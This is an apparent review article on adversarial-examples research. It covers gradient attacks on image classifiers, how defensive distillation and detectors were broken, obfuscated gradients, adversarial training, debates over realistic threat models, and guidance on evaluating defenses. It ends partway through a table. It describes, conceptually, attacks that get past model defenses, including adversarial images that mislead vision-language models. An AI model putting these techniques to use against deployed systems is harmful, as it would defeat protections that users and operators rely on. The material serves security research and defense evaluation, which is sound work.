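# Threat Models and Security Standards in Adversarial-Examples Research

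## What are adversarial examples, and why did the early defenses fail?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, the attacker changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and a model that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. Much of the literature uses the term only for inputs made by slightly changing one that the model gets right. From 2016, researchers published many defenses and presented most of them as security work, but attackers soon broke most of those that anyone re-tested. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that these defenses assumed an attacker unlike any real one, and in February 2019, Carlini and colleagues set out how to test a defense. Attackers were still breaking new defenses after 2020.

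The models discussed here are classifiers, which take an input, such as the pixel values of an image, compute a score for each label in a fixed set, and output the highest-scoring label. Most of the experiments below use one of three labeled image datasets: MNIST (small grayscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color images of ten kinds of object), and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

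Security researchers had studied the problem for years before the work extended to images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005, who fooled linear spam filters with a few well-chosen changes to an email, and to Barreno and colleagues, who categorized the possible attacks on learning systems in 2006. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues got malicious PDF files past several kinds of malware detector, with a limit on how much the attacker could change each file (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*).

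The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to assorted photographs that caused AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label every one an ostrich. On MNIST, a network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while designed changes less than a tenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

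### The attacker's problem

To train a classifier, a developer picks a loss function L, which is large when the model's scores for an input x point away from its correct label y, and adjusts the model's weights until the loss is low. The attacker leaves the weights alone, changes the input, and wants the loss high:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image, one number per pixel value. The bars denote its size, which can be at most ε, the perturbation budget. The size is usually an ℓp norm, which raises the absolute value of each entry of δ to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, only the largest entry counts. This limit, ℓ∞, became the usual choice, and under it the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. (By a loose extension of the notation, ℓ0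 is the number of changed pixels.) A common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps on a 256-step brightness scale, or 0.031 when brightness runs from 0 to 1.

Nobody can try every δ, so attackers follow the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Projected gradient descent, a stronger version, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

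Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly when each one is subjected to such an attack; clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. True robust accuracy depends on the worst δ in the budget, but a real attack finds only the worst δ that its algorithm can reach, so the measured value is an upper bound. This measurement can't distinguish a sound defense from a bad search, and most of what went wrong between 2016 and 2018 came from this problem.

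A robustness figure also means little without a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which the defense should hold. The attacker may want any wrong label or, in a targeted attack, a particular one. In this literature, the attacker's capability is nearly always an ℓp budget. A white-box attacker knows the model and its defense completely. A black-box attacker can only query the model or train a similar network and attack that instead, relying on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models.

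### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.01 or -0.01, and the total for a picture of a cat is +0.5. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1.

So the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but the 1,000 changes add up to 1.0, so the score falls from +0.5 to −0.5 and the label changes from cat to dog. If the attacker had chosen each direction at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.03.

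Goodfellow and colleagues explained that, in general, an attacker with a budget of ε per input can move the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. This total grows with the number of inputs, of which an image has many, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

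It is less clear whether the same arithmetic explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build modern networks to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train, and the success of their one-step attack supported this argument. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea directly and found that networks behaved less linearly in the direction of the one-step attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the theory requires. The linear example still illustrates how small changes accumulate, but this finding casts doubt on it as a full account of deep networks.

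### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), looked like the strongest of the early defenses. It works on the softmax, the last stage of a classifier, which turns raw scores into probabilities. The developer divides the raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax; a high T makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains one network at a high T and relabels the training images with that network's output probabilities ("80% a seven, 20% a one"). The developer then trains a second network of the same shape on those labels, again at a high T, and sets T back to 1 when using it.

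Defensive distillation reportedly cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients that attackers use, by a factor as large as 10³⁰, which seemed to explain the results. Papernot and colleagues took the smaller gradients as a sign of a smoother and less sensitive model. On 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

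That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defense in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. After small fixes to a standard attack, they made the distilled network give the wrong label of their choice to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded less often on an undefended network (86%), but they had tuned it for the distilled one.

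The failure they diagnosed kept recurring in later defenses. A network that trains with its raw scores divided by T = 100 learns to make those scores about 100 times larger. When T is set back to 1, the inflated scores go into the softmax undivided. A 5-point lead for the top label over the runner-up becomes a 500-point lead, and the runner-up's probability falls to around e⁻⁵⁰⁰. That is far below the smallest number 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so the computer stores zero. This saturation of the softmax makes the gradient zero too, so the network looks smooth and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. The main repair to the attack was to divide the scores by T again before computing the gradient.

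Later in 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced three new attacks, one each for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. All three succeeded 100% of the time on every distilled network they tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature T had no effect on how large a change the ℓ2 attack needed, although higher temperatures had seemed to give more robustness. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed even when they divided the scores by T.

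### Ten detectors

Since nobody could get models to label adversarial examples correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers, first against an attacker who did not know about the detector and then against a white-box attacker who knew everything about it. Against the white-box attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

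Many detectors had worked well against the attacks their designers tried. One scheme gave the network an extra label meaning "adversarial" and trained it on attacked images. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know could treat the extra label as one more answer to avoid, which worked every time but required changes to the image about 10% larger. Another detector, which reads the inner layers of the network, caught 99% of images from simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 81% from a stronger one, while mistakenly flagging 28% of ordinary images.

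A third scheme relied on a statistical difference between natural and attacked images that turned out to be an artifact of MNIST. MNIST digits are centered on an empty background, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero, and typical attacks change those pixels. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The best of the ten detectors switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether its answer stayed stable. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They then averaged the loss over many random versions of the network, and the new attack evaded the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than before, but these were still invisible. They called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". It is also the clearest warning in the paper, because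 a tester who stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector worked.

### Gradient masking

Distillation hid the model's gradient but did not remove the inputs that the model misclassified. This is called gradient masking, and a rounding layer is another example.

With such a layer in front of the linear classifier from before, the model first rounds each of its 1,000 inputs to the nearest tenth. If one input changes from 0.42 to 0.43, the classifier receives 0.4 both times, so the score does not change. The same is true of every other input, unless it lies exactly halfway between two tenths. The slope is therefore zero in all 1,000 directions. An attack that steps along the gradient multiplies its step by zero and returns the original picture. The tester records a failed attack on every picture, and the robust accuracy comes out equal to the clean accuracy.

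Yet the model is no safer, because there is still a misclassified picture within the budget. Lowering that input from 0.42 to 0.32 means the classifier receives 0.3 instead of 0.4. Changing all 1,000 inputs by 0.1, each against the sign of its weight, lowers the score from +0.5 to −0.5, exactly as it did without the rounding (leaving aside inputs already at the end of their range).

To find it, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score but treats the layer as passing its input through unchanged when computing the slope. Rounding changes each value only a little, so this approximation is close. The slopes then equal the classifier's weights, and a single step of 0.1 per input is enough.

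*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) turned this trick into a general attack called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. When a layer does something more drastic than rounding, the attacker computes the gradient using a smooth function that resembles the layer, but still computes the score using the real layer. Using the substitute for both made the attack many times weaker or stopped it from working.

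They named two other ways a defense can make the gradient unreliable. If the model transforms each image at random, the gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages over many draws. If the defense involves a long chain of computation, gradients can shrink toward zero or grow extremely large as they pass through it. The attacker can again use an approximation, or restate the problem in variables that avoid the chain. They call all three problems "obfuscated gradients".

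### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues used the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, as a case study. They excluded two defenses that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security, leaving nine that claimed white-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, all within the threat models specified in the original papers.

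For some of them the reported and the remaining robust accuracy compare directly:

| Defense | Test images | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy left after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (the strongest) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
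| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding resembles the rounding layer. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and an attacker can get past it by replacing the hard steps with ramps. One of the input transformations reduced the number of brightness levels, which is just rounding. PixelDefend used a model of natural images to "purify" each input before classification. The PixelDefend paper had set aside an attack on the whole system as too hard to compute, and the paper on random resizing had called an attack over all the random choices "computationally impossible".

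Of the other three, a defense that drops neurons at random had its accuracy fall to 0%. The original evaluation used a single gradient step, computed from a single random draw. A detection method's accuracy fell to 5%, and the attacker did not need to know that the detector existed. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a near match from an image generator, was partially broken, with the attack working 45% of the time on MNIST.

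One of these failures was visible in advance. The thermometer encoding paper reported that a black-box attack, using adversarial images made for a different network, cut the model's accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does less damage than a black-box one is broken.

### Adversarial training

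The remaining two defenses did not obfuscate gradients, and both trained the model on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this in 2014, when training on one-step attacks cut the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that, when large perturbations were allowed, a network trained on one-step attacks overfitted to the narrow set of images they produce and had no resistance to an attack with many steps.

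Their version starts from the attacker's problem and wraps the developer's problem around it:

minimize over the weights θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In practice, for each batch of training images, the developer runs projected gradient descent to find a damaging δ for every image, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. If this search finds the worst-case δ, a low final loss guarantees robustness against every attack within the budget.

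The argument depends on that "if", which may not hold because the inner problem has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested it by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than theirs. This was not a proof, but it was considerably more evidence than the designers of the broken defenses had offered.

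On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, with the budget of 8 brightness steps, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. The same kind of network with ordinary training scored 95.2% on clean images. They published the models and invited others to break them.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 and could not push its accuracy below the claimed level; they measured 47%. The other defense that survived, a variant of the same method, also kept its claimed accuracy, but that was only about 16% at half the perturbation budget, where Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70%. Thermometer encoding's 30% accuracy came from a model that already included adversarial training, so the encoding had weakened a working defense.

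Adversarial training largely held within its stated budget, but its success was modest. The CIFAR-10 model still got more than half of its images wrong under changes few people would notice. Mądry and colleagues called this result "still far from satisfactory", though they also wrote that secure neural networks were within reach. The protection also depended closely on the attack used in training. On MNIST, accuracy fell sharply just past the budget of 0.3, and Athalye and colleagues pointed to evidence that training on ℓ∞ changes alone gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

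## Did the standard threat model describe any real attacker?

Nearly all the defenses described so far assumed the same attacker, who receives a random image from the test set and may change it by at most ε. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) asked whether such an attacker exists. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers that used these "standard rules". Many of the papers never stated the rules, so the team had to infer them from each paper's tests. They knew of no applied work that had used the rules to secure a real system.

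### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues started instead from what an attacker can submit, and sorted the possibilities into five "action spaces".

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling example |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
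| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | Getting a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the attacker's payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen. Their viewers can see the changes and don't mind, because they want the stream to evade detection. Spammers often build an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. Some of the other examples are less convincing, as Gilmer and colleagues admitted. For instance, a television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant needs to sound innocent only if somebody is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud.

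"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) looked for a real product or service where the attacker's changes had to be undetectable, and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps an attacker by providing deniability or more time before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different image.

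The ℓp distances used in the standard rules are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in any ℓp norm. Two altered copies can be at the same ℓ2 distance from the original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks plainly damaged.

### The stop sign

Papers most often justified the standard rules with a story in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign, causing a self-driving car to misread it and crash.

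An attacker who alters a road sign to fool a model doesn't need the changes to be tiny. The best-known experiment on physical signs, by Evtimov and colleagues in 2017, used obvious alterations. But the attacker still needs machine-learning expertise, and the altered sign has to fool a model the attacker may never have seen, from many angles and in changing light. The same attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no expertise and works against any model in any weather.

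Designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs even without an attacker, because signs blow over and some intersections lack the sign they should have. A classifier that resists tiny changes to an image but misreads ordinary signs more often may not be an improvement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) still lists road signs among its examples of security threats, but notes in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

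Gilmer and colleagues found similar problems with the other stories. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray that overexposes photographs of the license plate. An intruder who has to get past both a face-recognition system and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the computer. Malware authors can rewrite any part of their code that doesn't affect its function, so they have no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious file and change it slightly.

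### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check on any set of rules, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable, because each made some errors on such inputs.

Many defenses made it easier for an attacker to succeed by submitting ordinary images until the model misclassified one. This takes 20 tries on average against a model that gets 95% of ordinary images right, but only about 8 if a defense lowers that accuracy to 87%. Gilmer and colleagues cited eleven papers whose defenses reduced accuracy on ordinary images, including those on defensive distillation and on Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

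People already carry out something like this attack for fun. Not Hotdog is a phone app that detects whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Without needing to know anything about the model, Twitter users fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

The attack requires an attacker who has many inputs to choose from and can tolerate failed attempts. A troll who wants to post any obscene picture at all fits that description, but someone trying to post one particular photograph doesn't. A site may also ban the account after the first attempt.

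### A leading defense outside its rules

To show how little the standard rules covered, Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken under the ℓ∞ limit it was trained for. They imagined an attacker who wants to get an embarrassing picture of a particular person past a filter. The person must stay recognizable, but the changes can be as obvious as the attacker likes. Similarly, an altered MNIST digit must stay clearly readable.

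In one attack, the attacker could set the background pixels to any value, where background meant every pixel more than two steps from a bright part of the digit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A second attack drew a line at a random angle across the image. It used no information about the model and took a median of 6 queries to find an error.

Mądry and colleagues had never claimed to stop such attacks, so this did not break their defense, and Gilmer and colleagues called the result unsurprising. The altered images were so far from the originals that an ℓp budget large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, which have different correct labels. No model can be robust within such a budget, so raising ε under the standard rules can't produce a defense against this attacker.

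### How often do attackers appear?

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, used part of it to disagree with the others. The main text argues that a model with more errors should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them, and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method tries only one of the possible changes to an image, and most undefended models are very likely to misclassify the result.

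So Goodfellow wanted developers to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect attacks. Take two models with invented figures, close to those for Mądry and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10. The undefended model gets 95% of ordinary inputs right and 0% of attacked ones. The defended model gets 87% and 50%. If a share p of all inputs are attacks, the two are equally accurate overall when

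0.95(1 − p) = 0.87(1 − p) + 0.50p

which gives p = 0.08/0.58, or about 14%. If attacks are rarer than that, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes. A chart in the paper makes the same comparison with real models. One defense, adversarial logit pairing, was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks, and the chart's version of Mądry and colleagues' method was never the best choice at any rate of attack.

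The break-even point in the invented example depends heavily on the assumptions. It drops from 14% to 1.6% if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If a stronger attack cuts the defended model's accuracy under attack from 50% to 10%, the break-even point rises to 44%, and stronger attacks had turned up for most earlier defenses. The calculation also treats each attack as a single attempt. An attacker who can keep trying different images would need two tries, on average, to get past the defended model.

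Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, did a similar calculation from a company's point of view. They assumed that an ordinary model had 95% accuracy, that 1% of inputs were attacks and, generously, that attacks would fool the robust model no more often than ordinary inputs do. Even then, the robust model was worth using only if its accuracy was at least 94.05%, a loss of no more than 0.95 points. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had lost about 8. Raff and colleagues accepted that fraud can cost far more than an honest mistake, which could reverse the result. Goodfellow was therefore right that the trade-off depends on the attacker, but for many companies the defense probably isn't worth the lost accuracy.

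### Are the standard rules a minimum test?

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, agreed that ℓp limits match real threats poorly and that a model robust within them can still fail against a realistic attacker. They still defended the standard rules because they thought a model that fails within the limits will "almost certainly" fail realistic tests too.

A model that fails against the standard attacker also fails against a realistic attacker who can do everything the standard one can. For example, someone uploading a banned picture controls every pixel in the file, and a change too small to notice leaves the content intact. The uploader can therefore use any change available to the standard attacker.

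The inference fails when the real attacker can't make some of the small changes. Many malware detectors turn a file into a list of numbers, and a small change to those numbers may not correspond to any program that still runs. Someone who prints a fake sign chooses the ink, but the pixel values that reach the model also depend on the camera, the light and the distance. A model could therefore fail the standard test only on changes that these attackers can never produce. Even if an attacker could make a harmful change, they may have little chance of finding it without the model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues noted some of this themselves, including that malware authors don't need to keep their changes small and that a detector's features can be hard to work out.

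Even where the inference holds, it works in only one direction, as the MNIST network showed. Progress on ℓp limits therefore helps security only if the methods carry over to other attacks. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues hoped they would, and intended the ℓp problem as a toy problem that was easy to score. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought the best solutions mostly trained on the metric itself and didn't seem to carry over.

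Some reasons to study small changes don't involve an attacker. Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, thought that adversarial examples deserved serious concern but that most explanations of why were "overly literal". Olsson distinguished unsolved research problems from real-world threats, and valued small-change examples as proof that a certain kind of failure exists. A system that is safe only if its classifier never makes an obvious mistake is unsafe, whether or not anyone wants to attack it. Carlini and colleagues also pointed out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs, whereas a deliberate search might find it.

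This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't support many papers' claim that their defenses made deployed systems more secure. Gilmer and colleagues had suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning and dropping the security claim.

### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues had argued mostly from scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for actual cases. They searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a security company whose commercial detector uses image classifiers to recognize phishing pages, which imitate a real site to steal passwords.

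In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the most commonly targeted sites. Two researchers went through about half of these by eye until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks of the kind phishers have used for decades, often several at once: 25 pages altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, and 20 cropped the image. Others misspelled words such as "password".

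This method would have missed many of the attacks that the standard rules describe. People picking out pages by eye will find visible tricks, and a page that the detector misclassified with high confidence would never have reached the "unsure" pile. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rule out gradient-based attacks, saying in a February 2023 talk, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Still, the study shows that simple visible tricks can work on a commercial system, which gives attackers little reason to use anything harder. The cropped logos are also adversarial examples in the broad sense, although they don't follow the standard rules.

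Apruzzese and colleagues also described how Facebook fights spam. A spammer has to get past checks for automation, for fake or stolen accounts, and for unusual behavior before reaching the content classifiers that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, so it's hard to learn from repeated queries.

In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team first planned to train a copy of the detectors. They decided this would take too many queries and instead changed the pages' code by hand. But the contest ranked teams partly by how few queries they used, so a criminal might have chosen differently.

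Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the usual attacker had too much knowledge and too many free queries, which is almost the reverse of Gilmer and colleagues' complaint. One published attack on a hospital's access monitor assumed a doctor or nurse who knew the monitoring model completely and could see at least 30% of a week's access records, or about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimated that a doctor working all seven days would see 140. The two complaints are compatible because the standard attacker is unrealistically limited in the changes it can make and often unrealistically well informed.

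Real criminal cases are scarce. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases and found only one in which criminals fooled a model for money. The criminals used other people's photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the criminals fed the fake images directly to the software through a modified phone. They did not need to keep changes to an image small. Raff and colleagues thought that fingerprints or in-person registration would have greatly reduced the risk.

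Raff and colleagues did think that some organizations need robust models, such as banks, governments, and companies whose software attackers can reverse-engineer on their own machines. In one of their cases, outsiders got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance by adding strings copied from its list of trusted software. Raff and colleagues saw few good remedies other than a more robust model. But these attackers, too, could add as much as the file could hold.

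### When the change has to be invisible

The case that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find in 2018 may now exist. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. People ask these models whether a news photograph is genuine or which of two watches to buy, and they assume that the answer is about the picture they see. An attacker can post a picture altered so that the model interprets it as something else. The user then sees an ordinary photograph and a confident answer, with no sign that the two don't match. An obvious alteration would warn the user, so this attacker has a reason to keep the change hard to see.

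Zhang and colleagues made hundreds of attempts to get models to misidentify people or accept explicit images, and succeeded 22–100% of the time across six models. The 100% rate came from the explicit images, which have to fool the model but remain recognizable to people. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this is a content-preserving attack, which doesn't require the changes to the image to be invisible. Attempts to make a model name a particular wrong person succeeded 22–54% of the time.

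Even this attacker doesn't quite fit the standard threat model, because the attacker chooses the picture and can succeed without fooling everyone. A false story spreads even if some readers notice something odd. Zhang and colleagues said their changes were not fully imperceptible and that attentive users might spot them, especially in high-resolution images. They ran all the attacks themselves and reported no real-world use.

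## How should a defense be tested?

Carlini and colleagues published the guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* in February 2019. The group included people who had built defenses and people who had broken them. Carlini and Athalye had broken most of the defenses described above. Papernot had helped design defensive distillation, and Mądry and Tsipras had worked on the form of adversarial training that survived.

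The nine authors called the guide a "living document" because they expected new mistakes to replace the common ones of the time. They put the source text in a public repository, *adv eval paper*, and invited anyone to propose changes. By June 2025, the text had gained some advice, such as restarting each attack from several random points, but the changelog listed only two entries, both from the guide's first few days.

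Carlini and colleagues gave three reasons to study robustness. The first two are to stop real attackers and to find rare failures that random testing would miss, such as in a self-driving car's vision. The third is to compare models with people, since small changes to the input can make a model that normally outperforms people do no better than random guessing. The right test depends partly on the reason. Someone protecting a particular spam filter might assume that the attacker can't see the model, but that assumption would make no sense when measuring a car's worst-case reliability. All three reasons still require an estimate of how badly the model can do, so the tester should assume an attacker who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack.

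### What counts as a break

The claim that a model is "robust to adversarial examples" is too vague to test, because it sets no limits on what the attacker knows or how much they can change the image. Anyone could refute it by blacking out the whole image, unless the model's designers can dismiss every successful attack as too large or too well informed, in which case nothing could refute it. Carlini and colleagues therefore treated the threat model as part of the defense. A single good attack can refute a specific claim, such as at least 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the whole system and changes no pixel value by more than 8 brightness steps.

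However, no number of failed attacks can prove such a claim. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes a basic asymmetry in computer security, in which observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure.

Attackers have to stay within the threat model too. If a defense claims to resist changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.5, an attack that changes every pixel value by 0.1 doesn't break it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that change has an ℓ2 size of about 5.5. Carlini and colleagues thought such attacks were still worth publishing, because they can show that a defense has little practical use.

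### What the attacker knows

Kerckhoffs' principle (1883) is that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues applied the same rule to defenses, and allowed a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

A defense may keep secret the random numbers its model draws afresh for each input, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. Athalye and colleagues had set a lower minimum for the attacker, who must know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it.

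Many people object that real attackers rarely know this much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, points out that intruders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that these detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query. Gilmer and colleagues quoted an earlier warning by Huang and colleagues that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make a threat model "overly pessimistic".

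Carlini and colleagues replied that a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a model passes the white-box test, its designer doesn't have to guess what attackers will find out about it.

Keeping the model secret may also protect it less than it seems. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) called white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems. They tested attackers who could neither see nor query the target model and so built their images on other models. The best attack raised the average error rate of undefended CIFAR-10 models from 6% to 98%, and that of undefended ImageNet models from 24% to 71%. The error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models rose much less, from 12% to at most 29%.

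Fenaux and colleagues also estimated what a defender gains by hiding whether the model has a defense. Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. But their attackers had models trained on the same public images as the target. Someone attacking a detector trained on a company's private data would not have models trained on the same data.

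So the reply justifies white-box testing for a designer who wants to claim security without relying on secrecy, but a defense that fails a white-box test may still help against the attackers a company actually faces.

### Why old attacks prove little

In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a web page that the 2019 paper replaced, Carlini (2018) used a toy cipher to explain the problem. Rot-13 encrypts a message by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and an attacker decrypts it by moving the letters back. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails, but the cipher isn't any more secure, because the attacker can switch to 14 as well.

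A designer can make almost any fixed attack on a classifier fail by changing some detail the attack relied on. Carlini estimated that well over half of the 200 or more defense papers then online described defenses that already stopped attacks that did not adapt, so a new defense that does only this adds nothing. It's also misleading to rank a defense with 90% accuracy against old attacks above one with 10% accuracy against attacks designed for it.

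For this reason, Carlini and colleagues considered the adaptive attack the most important part of any defense paper. Once the design is final, the defense's designers should try as hard as they can to defeat it. They should attack the whole system, including any detector or preprocessing step, and ask why existing attacks might fail and how to repair them. If the model uses randomness, they should also check that the attack works with the randomness fixed. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.

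It also helps for the designers to remove every component meant to protect the model and then attack it again. If the model still looks robust, something else is interfering with the attack. A new attack needs to be tested on a model already known to be insecure, because it's easy to write an attack that doesn't work on any model.

Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for testing a defense only against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not making this clear, and asked others to stop citing the study in support of testing only against that attacker. Running a standard program isn't enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) found that no single strategy would have worked against all the defenses it examined.

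### Sanity checks

An adaptive attack can still contain a mistake, so Carlini and colleagues listed results that any sound evaluation should produce, five of which are especially useful.

| What should happen | Why | Likely problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
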